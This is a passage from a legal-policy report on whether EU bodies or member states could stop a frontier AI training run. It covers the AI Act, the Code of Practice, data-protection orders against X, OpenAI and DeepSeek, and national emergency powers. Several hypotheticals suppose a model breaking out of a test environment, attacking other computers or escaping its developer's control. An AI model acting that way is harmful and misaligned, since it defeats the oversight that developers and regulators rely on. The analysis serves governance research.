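This would help with finding out that a run is happening, but the notice can be brief. Under the guidelines, it consists mainly of the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and the method used to estimate it. Mistral would not need the Commission's permission, or even a reply, to start the run. It could argue that the model posed no systemic risk, but it could not rely on safeguards it planned to add, and its duties would continue while the Commission considered the argument. If Mistral failed to notify it, the Commission could classify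 the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative and fine the company.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter contains a commitment that looks much closer to a duty to stop. According to the passages Pistillo quotes, signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, and they will assess those risks throughout the model's lifecycle.

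The company itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own safety framework. If it decided that they were, the Commission would have to show that the criteria or the assessment were inadequate. The commitment would be most useful against a company that kept training after its own test results had plainly failed its criteria.

The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories' reports must describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they intend to develop that model over the next six months. These reports could show officials internal research use that they had no other way of seeing.

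The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign.

The Commission can fine a signatory for conduct that breaks the Code only if that conduct also breaches the Act, and the Act's usual limit on fines applies. Following the Code can reduce a fine. A company that does not sign the Code has the same statutory duties, but must demonstrate compliance in another way and may receive more requests for information and access. Since the Code is only a means of complying with the Act, Mistral's signature cannot give the Commission power over training that the Act excludes.

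### Do any duties apply before release?

The Commission's guidelines imply that duties start during training if a company intends to release the model in the EU. They tell companies training a model "with a view to placing it on the market" to contact the AI Office if they expect difficulty complying, and say that risk assessment should continue throughout the lifecycle. The Commission's *General FAQ* also tells providers to notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk". Article 52 provides the best support for this reading. Recital 112 explains that developers plan their computing needs in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. That explanation would be odd if no duty could arise until release.

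However, Article 2(8) makes no exception for developers that intend to release their models. Most commercial developers do, so such an exception would leave the exclusion with little effect. It would also be easy to avoid, because a company could say during training that it had not decided whether to release the model in Europe, then release it there afterwards.

On the opposite reading, nothing is enforceable before release. This reading closely follows the wording of Article 2(8) and the definition of a provider, and recital 97 says the obligations should apply "once" a model is on the market. Apollo Research's *Internal deployment EU AI Act*, a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's work, placed both pretraining and post-training outside the Act. The newer summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* gives only "experimentation and planning" as examples of what is excluded.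 Pistillo now leaves open whether the exclusion covers all development before deployment or only some of it.

The weakness of this second reading is that the duty to notify early would rarely apply. It would still apply if a company had released a model below the threshold and then planned enough extra training to cross it. But recital 112 discusses the planning of training in general, and nothing in it suggests that legislators had only this unusual case in mind.

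A middle position fits the text better. Article 52 is a specific rule, so it can require early notice despite the general exclusion. The other duties become enforceable when the company places the model on the market. The Commission could then examine how the company had managed risk during training and fine it for serious failures. A careless company might face no consequences under the Act if it never released or used the model. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the point.

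Even if the Commission's broader reading is right, using it to halt a run would be slow. After evaluating the partly trained model, the Commission could ask Mistral to reduce the risk, and might argue that only a pause would be enough. Mistral would cite Article 2(8) in reply. On the estimates for the normal path in Case B, the Commission would need 22 weeks to get from an alert to a request, and a 90-day run would have finished by then.

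### Would an amendment settle it?

Legislators could remove much of the doubt by naming internal use in the Act. Pistillo notes that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Naming internal use in the AI Act would cover the finished model in Mistral's coding tool, but a power to stop training would need a further change, since Article 2(8) would still exclude development before any use.

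The Commission did not propose either change when it reopened the Act in November 2025. Its draft of the Digital Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63), according to Osborne Clarke's markup. The draft focused on reducing burdens on companies, and a new power over unreleased models would have added to them.

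## Has a European authority ever stopped an AI model's training?

No European authority appears to have ordered a company to stop training an AI model altogether. The nearest precedents come from data protection law, which regulators have used to stop companies training on particular people's data. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator took the social media company X to court, and within days X agreed to stop using a set of European users' posts to train its Grok models. The EU's digital services and competition laws also allow interim measures, but these deal with services and markets.

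### The powers over personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and using it to train a model. It therefore applies during development, which the AI Act largely excludes. Under Article 58(2)(f), a national data protection authority can limit a company's processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it. The authority must identify a problem with how the company handles personal data, but it need not show that the model is dangerous. A company that defies a ban risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

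If a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally takes the lead and consults the others, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The Irish authority leads on X, Meta and OpenAI because all three have their European bases in Ireland. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it on its own territory.

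In an emergency, Article 66 lets an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights bypass the usual cooperation and impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent binding decision. The Board must adopt that decision within two weeks.

### Ireland's case against X

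On 7 May 2024, X began processing its European users' public posts to train Grok. Users could object by making their accounts private or contacting the company, but X did not add a dedicated opt-out until mid-July. Some users got the opt-out even later because of what X called "a technical mistake", according to RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop, or at least to postpone the next version of Grok, and X refused.

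The DPC then turned to section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which it had never used before. The Irish Statute Book's *Circumstances in which application may be made to the High Court* allows the DPC to apply to the court when it considers that there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. The court can suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing. It can also stop a company from sending the data outside the EU, which could matter to a company that collects data in Dublin and trains its models in the United States. In the most urgent cases, the court can make an interim order without hearing the company first. That order lasts at most seven working days and takes effect once the company has been notified.

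The DPC did not need such an order. Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds first heard the application on Tuesday 6 August and allowed the DPC to serve it on X at short notice (The Irish Times, *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data concerns*, 2024). On Thursday X asked for more time to respond. The judge would not adjourn the case without an undertaking, a formal promise to the court, so X agreed to stop the processing at 10.30 on Friday morning. The undertaking came two days after the first hearing, but X had already been using the data for three months.

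X agreed to suspend its processing of some personal data but could still train Grok on other data. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes an undertaking that covered personal data in European users' public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August. X's lawyer told the court that the company had used less than 0.001% of these users' public posts. The published terms did not require X to postpone the next version of Grok.

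The case ended on 4 September, when X made the undertaking permanent. Its lawyer said the company had already deleted the data, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), and the court struck out the proceedings without making any further order. The reported terms did not require X to delete or retrain any model already trained on the posts. X denied throughout that it had broken the law, and no judge ruled on the question. The case shows that the threat of an order can work quickly, but the High Court never decided whether to grant the orders the DPC wanted, which X had called "draconian".

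### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted without going to court. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI had a data breach affecting ChatGPT. Ten days later, the Garante's president used Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR to temporarily ban the company from processing the data of people in Italy. He signed the order alone because the matter was urgent, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy.

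The Garante's concerns included how OpenAI had trained its models, but it did not demand that training stop. Its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, with two more to follow. OpenAI had to explain to the public how it used personal data for training and let people object. Its legal basis for training on users' data had to be either consent or "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that requires a company to weigh its own interests against people's rights. It also had to ask users their age. OpenAI made changes, and the Garante let ChatGPT return at the end of April. OpenAI had lost the Italian market for about four weeks, while its models stayed in use elsewhere.

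In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision a year later. In February 2024, before the fine, the DPC had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before then. The court disagreed, holding that the Garante should have transferred the whole case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

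The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. It also did not rule on the 2023 ban, which OpenAI had not challenged in that case. But the judgment makes it harder for a national authority to act alone. A foreign developer can gain a lead authority by opening an office in the EU, even during a case, and other authorities would then need to use Article 66 to take urgent measures of their own.

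The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it announced a request for information to the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot, which replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this answer wholly inadequate, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Two days after announcing the request, it banned the companies from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that this ban was definitive, whereas the one on ChatGPT had been temporary. It was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The companies had 60 days to challenge the ban in court, but no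 court appears to have ruled on it. The ban does not prevent DeepSeek from training its next model in Hangzhou, as long as it leaves out Italian users' data.

### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

The longest interruption to training was negotiated. In June 2024 the DPC persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train language models on European adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on personal data in AI models at the DPC's request, and Meta improved its privacy notices, made it easier to object and added technical safeguards. Like X's undertaking, the pause covered only one source of data, and Meta could still train on others.

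In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on this data on 27 May. A German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied on 12 May for an injunction to prevent it. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would be as effective, because training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably anonymise in full. The court also gave weight to users having known about the plans since the previous year and being able to object. The decision was final in the urgent proceedings, though the association could still bring a full case.

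The Hamburg data protection authority had meanwhile begun its own urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of Meta's training for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). At the Cologne hearing, however, the Hamburg commissioner accepted that training on posts published after mid-2024 could be lawful. The DPC, as lead authority, planned to monitor the training and take no action against it. A court deciding within days will probably give the lead authority's view a lot of weight, so a request to stop training would have a better chance with the DPC behind it, as in the case against X.

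### Removing the data and carrying on

A company can comply with a data protection order by removing the personal data and continuing to train. This was easy for X, which gave up a small set of posts. Removing all personal data from text gathered across the web would be much harder, since names and biographical details appear throughout it. If France's authority, the CNIL, banned Mistral from using any personal data in a pretraining run, the company might have to stop for weeks while its engineers filtered the dataset. For Case A, such a ban would come closer to a halt order than anything the AI Act clearly allows.

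No authority has yet imposed such a broad ban on a frontier developer. The CNIL would have to justify it as a response to a data protection problem, and Mistral would cite the Cologne ruling against it. If officials were really worried about the model's ability to attack computer systems, Mistral could also challenge the order for using a privacy law for another purpose. The order would also have less effect in post-training, where a model can practise programming or mathematics on exercises that contain nobody's personal data. Those exercises may be what makes the model dangerous.

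### Interim measures under the Digital Services Act

The strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to public security, elections and users' health.

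Once the Commission has opened proceedings against a service like this, Article 70 of the DSA allows it to order interim measures. The matter must be urgent because users risk serious damage, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the DSA. The measures last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. The conditions resemble those for interim measures under the AI Act's procedural rules, but the DSA itself grants this power and gives the Commission stronger means of enforcement. A provider that ignores an interim measure risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as well as daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

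The Commission could use this power to make OpenAI disable a ChatGPT feature in the EU or, in a serious enough case, suspend the service there. The Commission could hardly base an order on the new risk duties before the end of December, when OpenAI's four-month compliance period ends. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) explains that the Commission will also be able to investigate the systems behind the service. This might justify an order to replace the model that ChatGPT runs on, but not an order to stop training a successor that is not yet available to users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions about the designation.

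### AI assistants in WhatsApp

The Commission has issued an interim order about AI under competition law, but its purpose was to keep AI products available. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service to exclude general-purpose AI assistants other than its own. The Commission opened an investigation on 4 December and told Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might impose interim measures. Meta let its rivals back in on 4 March for a fee. The Commission judged that the fee had much the same effect as the ban, and sent further objections in April. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five days, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Meta said it would appeal.

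The Commission acted under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main competition procedure law. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that Article 8 allows temporary orders to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition during an investigation. The Commission also needs evidence that at first sight shows a breach, which in Meta's case meant the abuse of a dominant position. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls such orders, known as interim measures, a powerful but historically underused tool.

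The WhatsApp order dealt only with access to a service. A competition order might affect training if the Commission told a dominant company to stop using training data it had obtained by abusing its position. But a model's danger does not in itself harm competition, and stopping a leading developer would usually leave customers with fewer choices.

### How quickly the authorities acted

The intervals below start from different events, because each procedure began differently.

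| Case | Starting point | Result | Days | What the result covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Italy | Request for information announced, 28 January 2025 | Ban, 30 January | 2 | Italian users' data |
| X, Ireland | First hearing, 6 August 2024 | Undertaking, 8 August | 2 | Training on certain posts |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach, 20 March 2023 | Temporary ban, 30 March | 10 | Data of people in Italy; OpenAI blocked the service there |
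| Meta, Germany | Application, 12 May 2025 | Injunction refused, 23 May | 11 | Nothing; training could begin |
| WhatsApp, EU | Investigation opened, 4 December 2025 | Interim order, 9 June 2026 | 187 | Rivals' access to a service |

National data protection authorities and courts have therefore reached a result within days in cases they considered urgent. Ordinary GDPR enforcement is much slower. When the DPC ordered TikTok to suspend transfers of European users' data to China, it gave the company six months before the order took effect, and the High Court then put the order on hold while TikTok appealed, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

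In the WhatsApp case, the European Commission took almost 27 weeks to impose a measure meant for urgent cases, partly because it set out its objections twice and held a hearing. The Commission would probably act faster on an imminent threat to life than on a dispute over market access. Even so, the two weeks assumed earlier for an interim measure against Mistral is far less time than it took with WhatsApp.

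Where regulators acted quickly, they also had little trouble finding out what was happening. The press had reported the ChatGPT breach, DeepSeek's chatbot was available to the public, and the DPC had corresponded with X at length before going to court. A regulator might need months to learn as much about an unannounced training run.

These authorities examined privacy notices, opt-outs, the legal basis for using data and the terms of access to WhatsApp. Company documents provided much of the evidence, and no authority had to decide whether a model was dangerous. To stop a model because it might help people build weapons or escape its developer's control, an authority would need test results, experts to interpret them, and a court willing to act on a disputed forecast. A developer facing the loss of its main training run would also have far more reason to fight the order than these companies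 did. X gave up a small part of its data, and OpenAI lost one national market for a month.

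## Who holds emergency powers in Europe, the EU or its member states?

Emergency powers in Europe belong mainly to the member states. No EU institution has a standing power to stop a training run, but national governments could probably impose a halt within two weeks if enough of them voted for it in the Council. France could act against Mistral sooner by requisitioning its computing capacity. Germany and Italy have used security laws to take over companies or control their decisions, but those laws are poorly suited to AI developers.

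This division follows from the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), which allows the EU to act only where the member states have given it power in the treaties. Under Article 4(2), national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains some narrower reservations. Article 72 preserves states' responsibility for law and order alongside the EU's rules on borders, asylum and policing. Article 346 lets a state withhold sensitive information and protect security interests connected with the arms trade. During war or serious internal disturbances, Article 347 requires states to consult each other about measures that could disrupt the internal market.

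These articles affect how far EU law can restrict a government's ability to stop a company, but the power to stop it has to come from national law.

### Article 122 and the Russian assets

The EU's fastest route is Article 122(1) TFEU, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls the "emergency clause". It allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when supplies of energy or other products run short. The Commission proposes a measure and the Council decides by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament. A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a measure takes at least four states, so France could not veto one against Mistral on its own.

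In 2022, after Russia reduced gas supplies, the Council used Article 122 to coordinate cuts in gas consumption and cap the revenues of some electricity producers. In December 2025 it stretched the article much further, using it to ban transfers of the Russian central bank's frozen assets, worth €210 billion according to Euronews (2025). Sanctions had frozen the assets since 2022, but all 27 states had to agree to renew them every six months, according to the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2025). The new regulation removed the need for unanimous renewal. Twenty-five governments voted for it and two against, by written procedure, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025).

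To use Article 122, the Council had to present a security threat as an economic one. In the recitals to *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the Council argues that money reaching Russia could pay for sabotage, cyber attacks and a longer war, all of which would damage the EU economy. The resulting ban binds private financial institutions directly. The Commission could similarly argue that the Council should prohibit the training of a model able to break into banks and power grids until the developer can contain it, because such a model could cause severe economic disruption.

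That argument would be harder to win for an unfinished model. In the Russian case, the Council could cite damage that had already happened, including more than €365 billion of public support for energy costs. It also attributed the urgency to "external factors which are beyond the control of the Member States". France could control Mistral's training run, so the other governments would have to explain why they could not leave the matter to France. They might have a good answer if France were refusing to act. The Council described its ban as temporary and reversible, and a pause would fit that description because Mistral could resume from a saved copy.

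The EU courts may yet narrow the scope of Article 122. The Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026) records an action by Hungary to annul the regulation freezing the Russian central bank's assets, and the bank has brought its own action, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is really foreign policy, and that the Council exceeded the EU's powers by adopting it without unanimity. The European Parliament similarly contends that SAFE, a defence loan scheme worth up to €150 billion, pursues industrial policy and needed a different legal basis, according to a note from the Council of the EU (2025). Mistral could make a similar argument against a halt order, since the order's real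 purpose would be public safety.

Past cases give some idea of how soon the EU could act:

| Measure | Treaty basis | Commission proposal | Adoption | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian assets ban | Article 122 | 3 December 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 9 |
| Cuts in gas demand | Article 122 | 20 July 2022 | 5 August 2022 | 16 |
| SAFE defence loans | Article 122 | 19 March 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 |
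| Internal market emergency act | Article 114 and others | 19 September 2022 | 9 October 2024 | 751 |

The Russian assets regulation took effect the day after its publication, but the Commission had spent months working on the assets before proposing it. The table leaves out that preparation. For an unfamiliar AI model, officials would first have to agree on what the danger was.

### Article 114 and the internal market emergency act

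Article 114 TFEU, the main legal basis of the AI Act, lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve how the internal market works. Parliament and the Council must both agree to laws made under it, with the Council voting by qualified majority. Even the Digital Omnibus, which legislators treated as urgent, took about eight months, longer than Mistral's hypothetical 90-day run.

The EU could, however, use Article 114 to create a power to halt AI development in advance. In 2012 it used the article to let its financial markets regulator, ESMA, ban short selling (betting that a price will fall) when markets are under threat. The UK, then a member, argued that Article 114 could not be used to let an EU agency make binding decisions against particular firms. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in January 2014. A similar law could let the Commission or an agency suspend a training run while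 examining the model.

Such a law would have to improve how the internal market works as well as protect the public. In 2000 the Court annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade or fair competition between member states. The case for an EU law on AI training would be strongest if several states had adopted conflicting rules, or were about to.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), seems to offer a more immediate answer. It has applied since 29 May 2026, according to Agence Europe. In normal times, the Commission and member states monitor supply chains and run exercises. The Council can then activate a "vigilance mode" and an "emergency mode". According to EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*, the emergency mode requires concrete and reliable evidence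 of severe disruption to free movement or supply chains. The Council activates it by qualified majority for six months at a time.

The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act exists to keep goods, services and workers moving. *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* explains that the Commission wanted the power to make companies prioritise certain orders, but legislators removed the compulsory version. Even the original proposal would have forced companies to supply something, not to stop. A companion regulation from the European Parliament and Council (2024) strengthened emergency checks under six product laws, including those on machinery and protective equipment, but the AI Act is not one of them. Activating the emergency mode would therefore not let anyone stop Mistral's training.

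### France: emergency rule or requisition

Under a law of 3 April 1955, the French cabinet can declare a state of emergency by decree if there is imminent danger from serious breaches of public order, or an event that amounts to a public calamity. Only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. During the emergency, the interior minister and prefects, who represent the state locally, can impose curfews, close meeting places, search premises and place people under house arrest.

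France's 1955 state of emergency law gives the authorities no express power to shut down a company's computers. A prefect could keep staff out of the area around a data centre, but engineers could manage a training run remotely. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during the 2024 state of emergency there, but the app was already in public use. The government would also have to show that an unreleased model was an imminent danger to public order, which would be easier if another AI system had already caused a disaster.

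Article 16 of France's constitution would let the president order a halt directly, but only if two conditions were met. There must be a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments, and the threat must have interrupted the normal working of the constitutional authorities. A training run in Paris would not meet the second condition while the government and Parliament were still functioning, however dangerous the model. If both conditions are met, the president can take whatever measures the circumstances require after consulting the prime minister, the presidents of both chambers of Parliament and the Constitutional Council, none of whom has a veto. Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used Article 16, in 1961, after generals seized power in Algiers.

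Requisition under the defence code is a more practical route for Case A. A 2023 military planning law revised the code so that the cabinet can requisition people, companies, property and services by decree. The cabinet can use this power when there is a "current or foreseeable" threat to matters such as the protection of the population or activities essential to the life of the nation. A well-supported forecast could therefore be enough, and Parliament doesn't have to vote. The state must compensate the owner.

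Governments normally requisition things they need to use. Ministers would have to argue that they needed Mistral's chips to counter the threat, perhaps to test the model or to find the software flaws it could exploit. The training run would stop as soon as the state took over the machines. If ministers left the chips idle, Mistral could argue that the requisition was a disguised ban. The decree could not cover any chips that Mistral was using in Sweden.

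If a draft were ready and the cabinet agreed, the decree could probably take effect within a day or two. This is an estimate, because no French government appears to have requisitioned an AI developer's computers.

### Germany: concrete danger and the energy trusteeships

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, omits a general power to rule by decree because presidents of the Weimar Republic had used one to bypass parliament. A "state of defence" requires an armed attack or the imminent threat of one. The Bundestag, the lower house, must approve it by a two-thirds majority, and the Bundesrat, which represents the regional states, must consent. Other provisions deal with disasters and threats to the democratic order, mainly by letting governments deploy police and soldiers across regional borders, and none of these emergency powers is designed to stop a company's research.

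Ordinary police law could be more useful. In each of Germany's 16 states, authorities may take the measures necessary to avert a danger to public safety when no more specific law applies. If Mistral rented a data centre in Frankfurt, the authorities could order Mistral or the centre's owner to switch off the machines, possibly the same day. They can act only if there is a "concrete danger", meaning that harm is sufficiently likely in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. German courts accept a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, which would help an authority worried about a catastrophe.

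However, the courts distinguish a danger from the suspicion of one. In 2002 the Federal Administrative Court struck down rules in Lower Saxony that treated certain dog breeds as dangerous. Experts disagreed about whether breed alone made a dog dangerous, and the court held that precautions against such uncertain risks were a matter for the legislature. Experts disagree at least as much about how dangerous frontier models are. Evidence that Mistral's model had broken out of a test environment and was attacking other computers would probably satisfy the courts, but a general warning about models of its size probably would not.

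Germany took a more drastic step on 4 April 2022, when its economy ministry put Gazprom Germania, the German arm of the Russian gas company Gazprom, under the control of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. The ministry first relied on foreign trade law, because the Energy Security Act did not yet provide for trusteeship, and later moved the trusteeship to that act. The federal government nationalised the company that November.

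On 14 September 2022, Germany's economy ministry used the Energy Security Act to give the Bundesnetzagentur the shareholders' voting rights in Rosneft Deutschland and a sister company until 15 March 2023 (Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz, *Anordnung gemäß § 17 des Energiesicherungsgesetzes*, 2022). Business partners had been abandoning the companies because of their links to Russia and the sanctions, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*. Rosneft still owned the shares but lost control of the management (Reed Smith, *German fiduciary administration over Rosneft subsidiaries*, 2023).

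The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) upheld the order on 14 March 2023, one day before it was due to expire. The refinery at Schwedt was important because it supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport, according to the court's *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig* (2023). The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2023) held that a trusteeship must be necessary and proportionate. The ministry could act before fuel ran out, but the threatened losses of supply had to be more than minor and able to affect how the community functions, taking into account the area, the number of people and the likely duration.

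Germany could not use this law against an AI developer. Section 17 in TH Wildau's text of the *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* covers companies that run critical energy infrastructure and are at concrete risk of failing to do their job. Each order lasts up to six months, and the ministry can renew it. The purpose is to keep a company running, whereas a halt order would stop part of its work.

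The method would still suit a halt well. A trustee holding the shareholders' votes could replace Mistral's managers with people willing to stop the training run, and would keep control if the company tried to restart it. Germany would need a new law for this, but it has legislated quickly before. The government approved the bill containing section 17 in late April 2022, and the law was in force by late May. The Goods Availability Act, which the Netherlands invoked over the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, is not confined to energy.

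### Italy: a veto over company decisions

Italy's "golden power" lets the government intervene in companies with strategic assets. A 2012 decree-law created the current system, which at first focused on defence, energy, transport and communications. Later rules extended it to critical technologies, including AI. Companies must notify the government of certain transactions and internal decisions. The cabinet normally has 45 days to veto them or attach conditions, with extra time if it asks for more information. A company that ignores the cabinet's decision risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction.

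The conditions can give the government lasting influence. In 2023 Italy limited the role of the Chinese state-owned group Sinochem in the tyre maker Pirelli, even though Sinochem was the largest shareholder. Among other things, it decided that only an Italian shareholder could choose the chief executive.

In Case A, if the developer were Italian, the government would usually have nothing to veto, because starting a training run is not a merger, a sale of assets or a change of control. The law does cover decisions that change the purpose of a strategic asset, and the government might argue that assigning a public-service computing cluster to frontier training was such a change. But this would be an ambitious reading, and it wouldn't apply if the cluster had always been used for frontier training. The government would have a better opportunity if a foreign investor put money into the developer.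 It could approve the investment on condition that the company seek official consent for future large training runs, and could later enforce that condition.

### How EU law limits a national halt

Suppose the French government requisitions Mistral's chips and stops a training run. Mistral sells services in other member states and has shareholders there, including the Dutch company ASML. It could argue in a French court that the order restricts the free movement of services or capital. Governments may restrict free movement to protect public security, but only if the risk is "genuine, present, and sufficiently serious", according to Jones Day's *EU Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* (2026). Mistral would say that a model still in training poses no present risk.

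Mistral could also rely on the AI Act's harmonised rules. According to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act authorises the restriction. France would answer that Article 2(3) leaves states' national security powers intact. It could also cite Article 2(8), which excludes development before release from the Act and obstructs the Commission in Case A. If the Act does not regulate Mistral's training, it is hard to see how the Act could prevent France from regulating it.

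That defence would be weaker in Case B, where the model is already on sale. A French ban based on ordinary consumer safety would probably conflict with the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the model rules. France would need evidence of a real national security threat.

France also could not exempt its order from EU law simply by calling it a security measure. In April 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had refused to take in asylum seekers under an EU relocation scheme. They had invoked their responsibility for internal security under Article 72, but the Court held that a state must prove it needs to depart from EU law. That October, the Court held in a case on the retention of phone and internet data that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure outside EU law.

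A pending Estonian case raises the issue in a setting closer to AI. Elisa Eesti, a mobile operator, applied in 2022 to use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the Estonian authorities found that the equipment posed a security risk. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, concluded in March 2026 that states may exclude such equipment. According to the Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), a decision to do so must be proportionate and open to judicial review, and must rest on an assessment of the particular equipment and its intended use, not on "a general suspicion". She also considered that the operator would not normally be entitled to compensation.

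The opinion does not bind the Court. At the start of July 2026, a Bucharest court suspended Huawei's case against Romania to wait for the judgment (Moise, 2026, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*). If the Court follows Ćapeta, France will need an assessment of Mistral's own model and safeguards, and general studies of frontier models will not be enough.

Secret evidence would also cause difficulty. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, describes a Hungarian system in which immigration authorities had to follow the security agencies' opinions without being told the reasons for them. Since its *ZZ* judgment of 2013, the Court of Justice has required that a person facing such a decision be told at least the essence of the grounds. These are immigration cases, but Mistral could use the same right to an effective remedy to demand an outline of the evidence against it.

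A member state with a weak legal case for halting AI development is unlikely to succeed by relying on Articles 346 or 347. A general-purpose model is not military equipment merely because an army could use it, and an unfinished training run is not a serious internal disturbance. If a member state misused either article, the Commission or another member state could take it directly to the Court of Justice.

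### One EU power or 27 national ones

The best argument for a single EU power is that governments may protect their own companies. France would bear the economic cost of halting Mistral, but a dangerous model could harm people in every member state. In November 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the models on which other AI products depend. France was particularly concerned about the effect on Mistral. A government that had defended a company in this way might demand too much evidence before stopping it.

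A single EU power would also prevent a developer from moving a halted training run to another member state, and one decision could cover the developer, the data centre and customers in different countries. The AI Office already has expertise and access to company documents that most national governments lack. Emergency action at EU level has had some success. Just Security published a favourable assessment of key EU responses to the Covid pandemic, including the joint recovery fund.

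The opposing view is that voters must be able to hold someone responsible for a decision this serious. National governments control the police and intelligence services, and they answer to their own parliaments if a halt destroys a major company or fails to prevent an attack. The Commission is further removed from voters, and an order under Article 122 would make this worse because the European Parliament would have no vote. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that the article has been praised for its speed, but also that Parliament called in 2020 for limits on its use. Verfassungsblog (2025) argued in its criticism of SAFE that a lasting change of policy needs more democratic legitimacy than Article 122 can provide.

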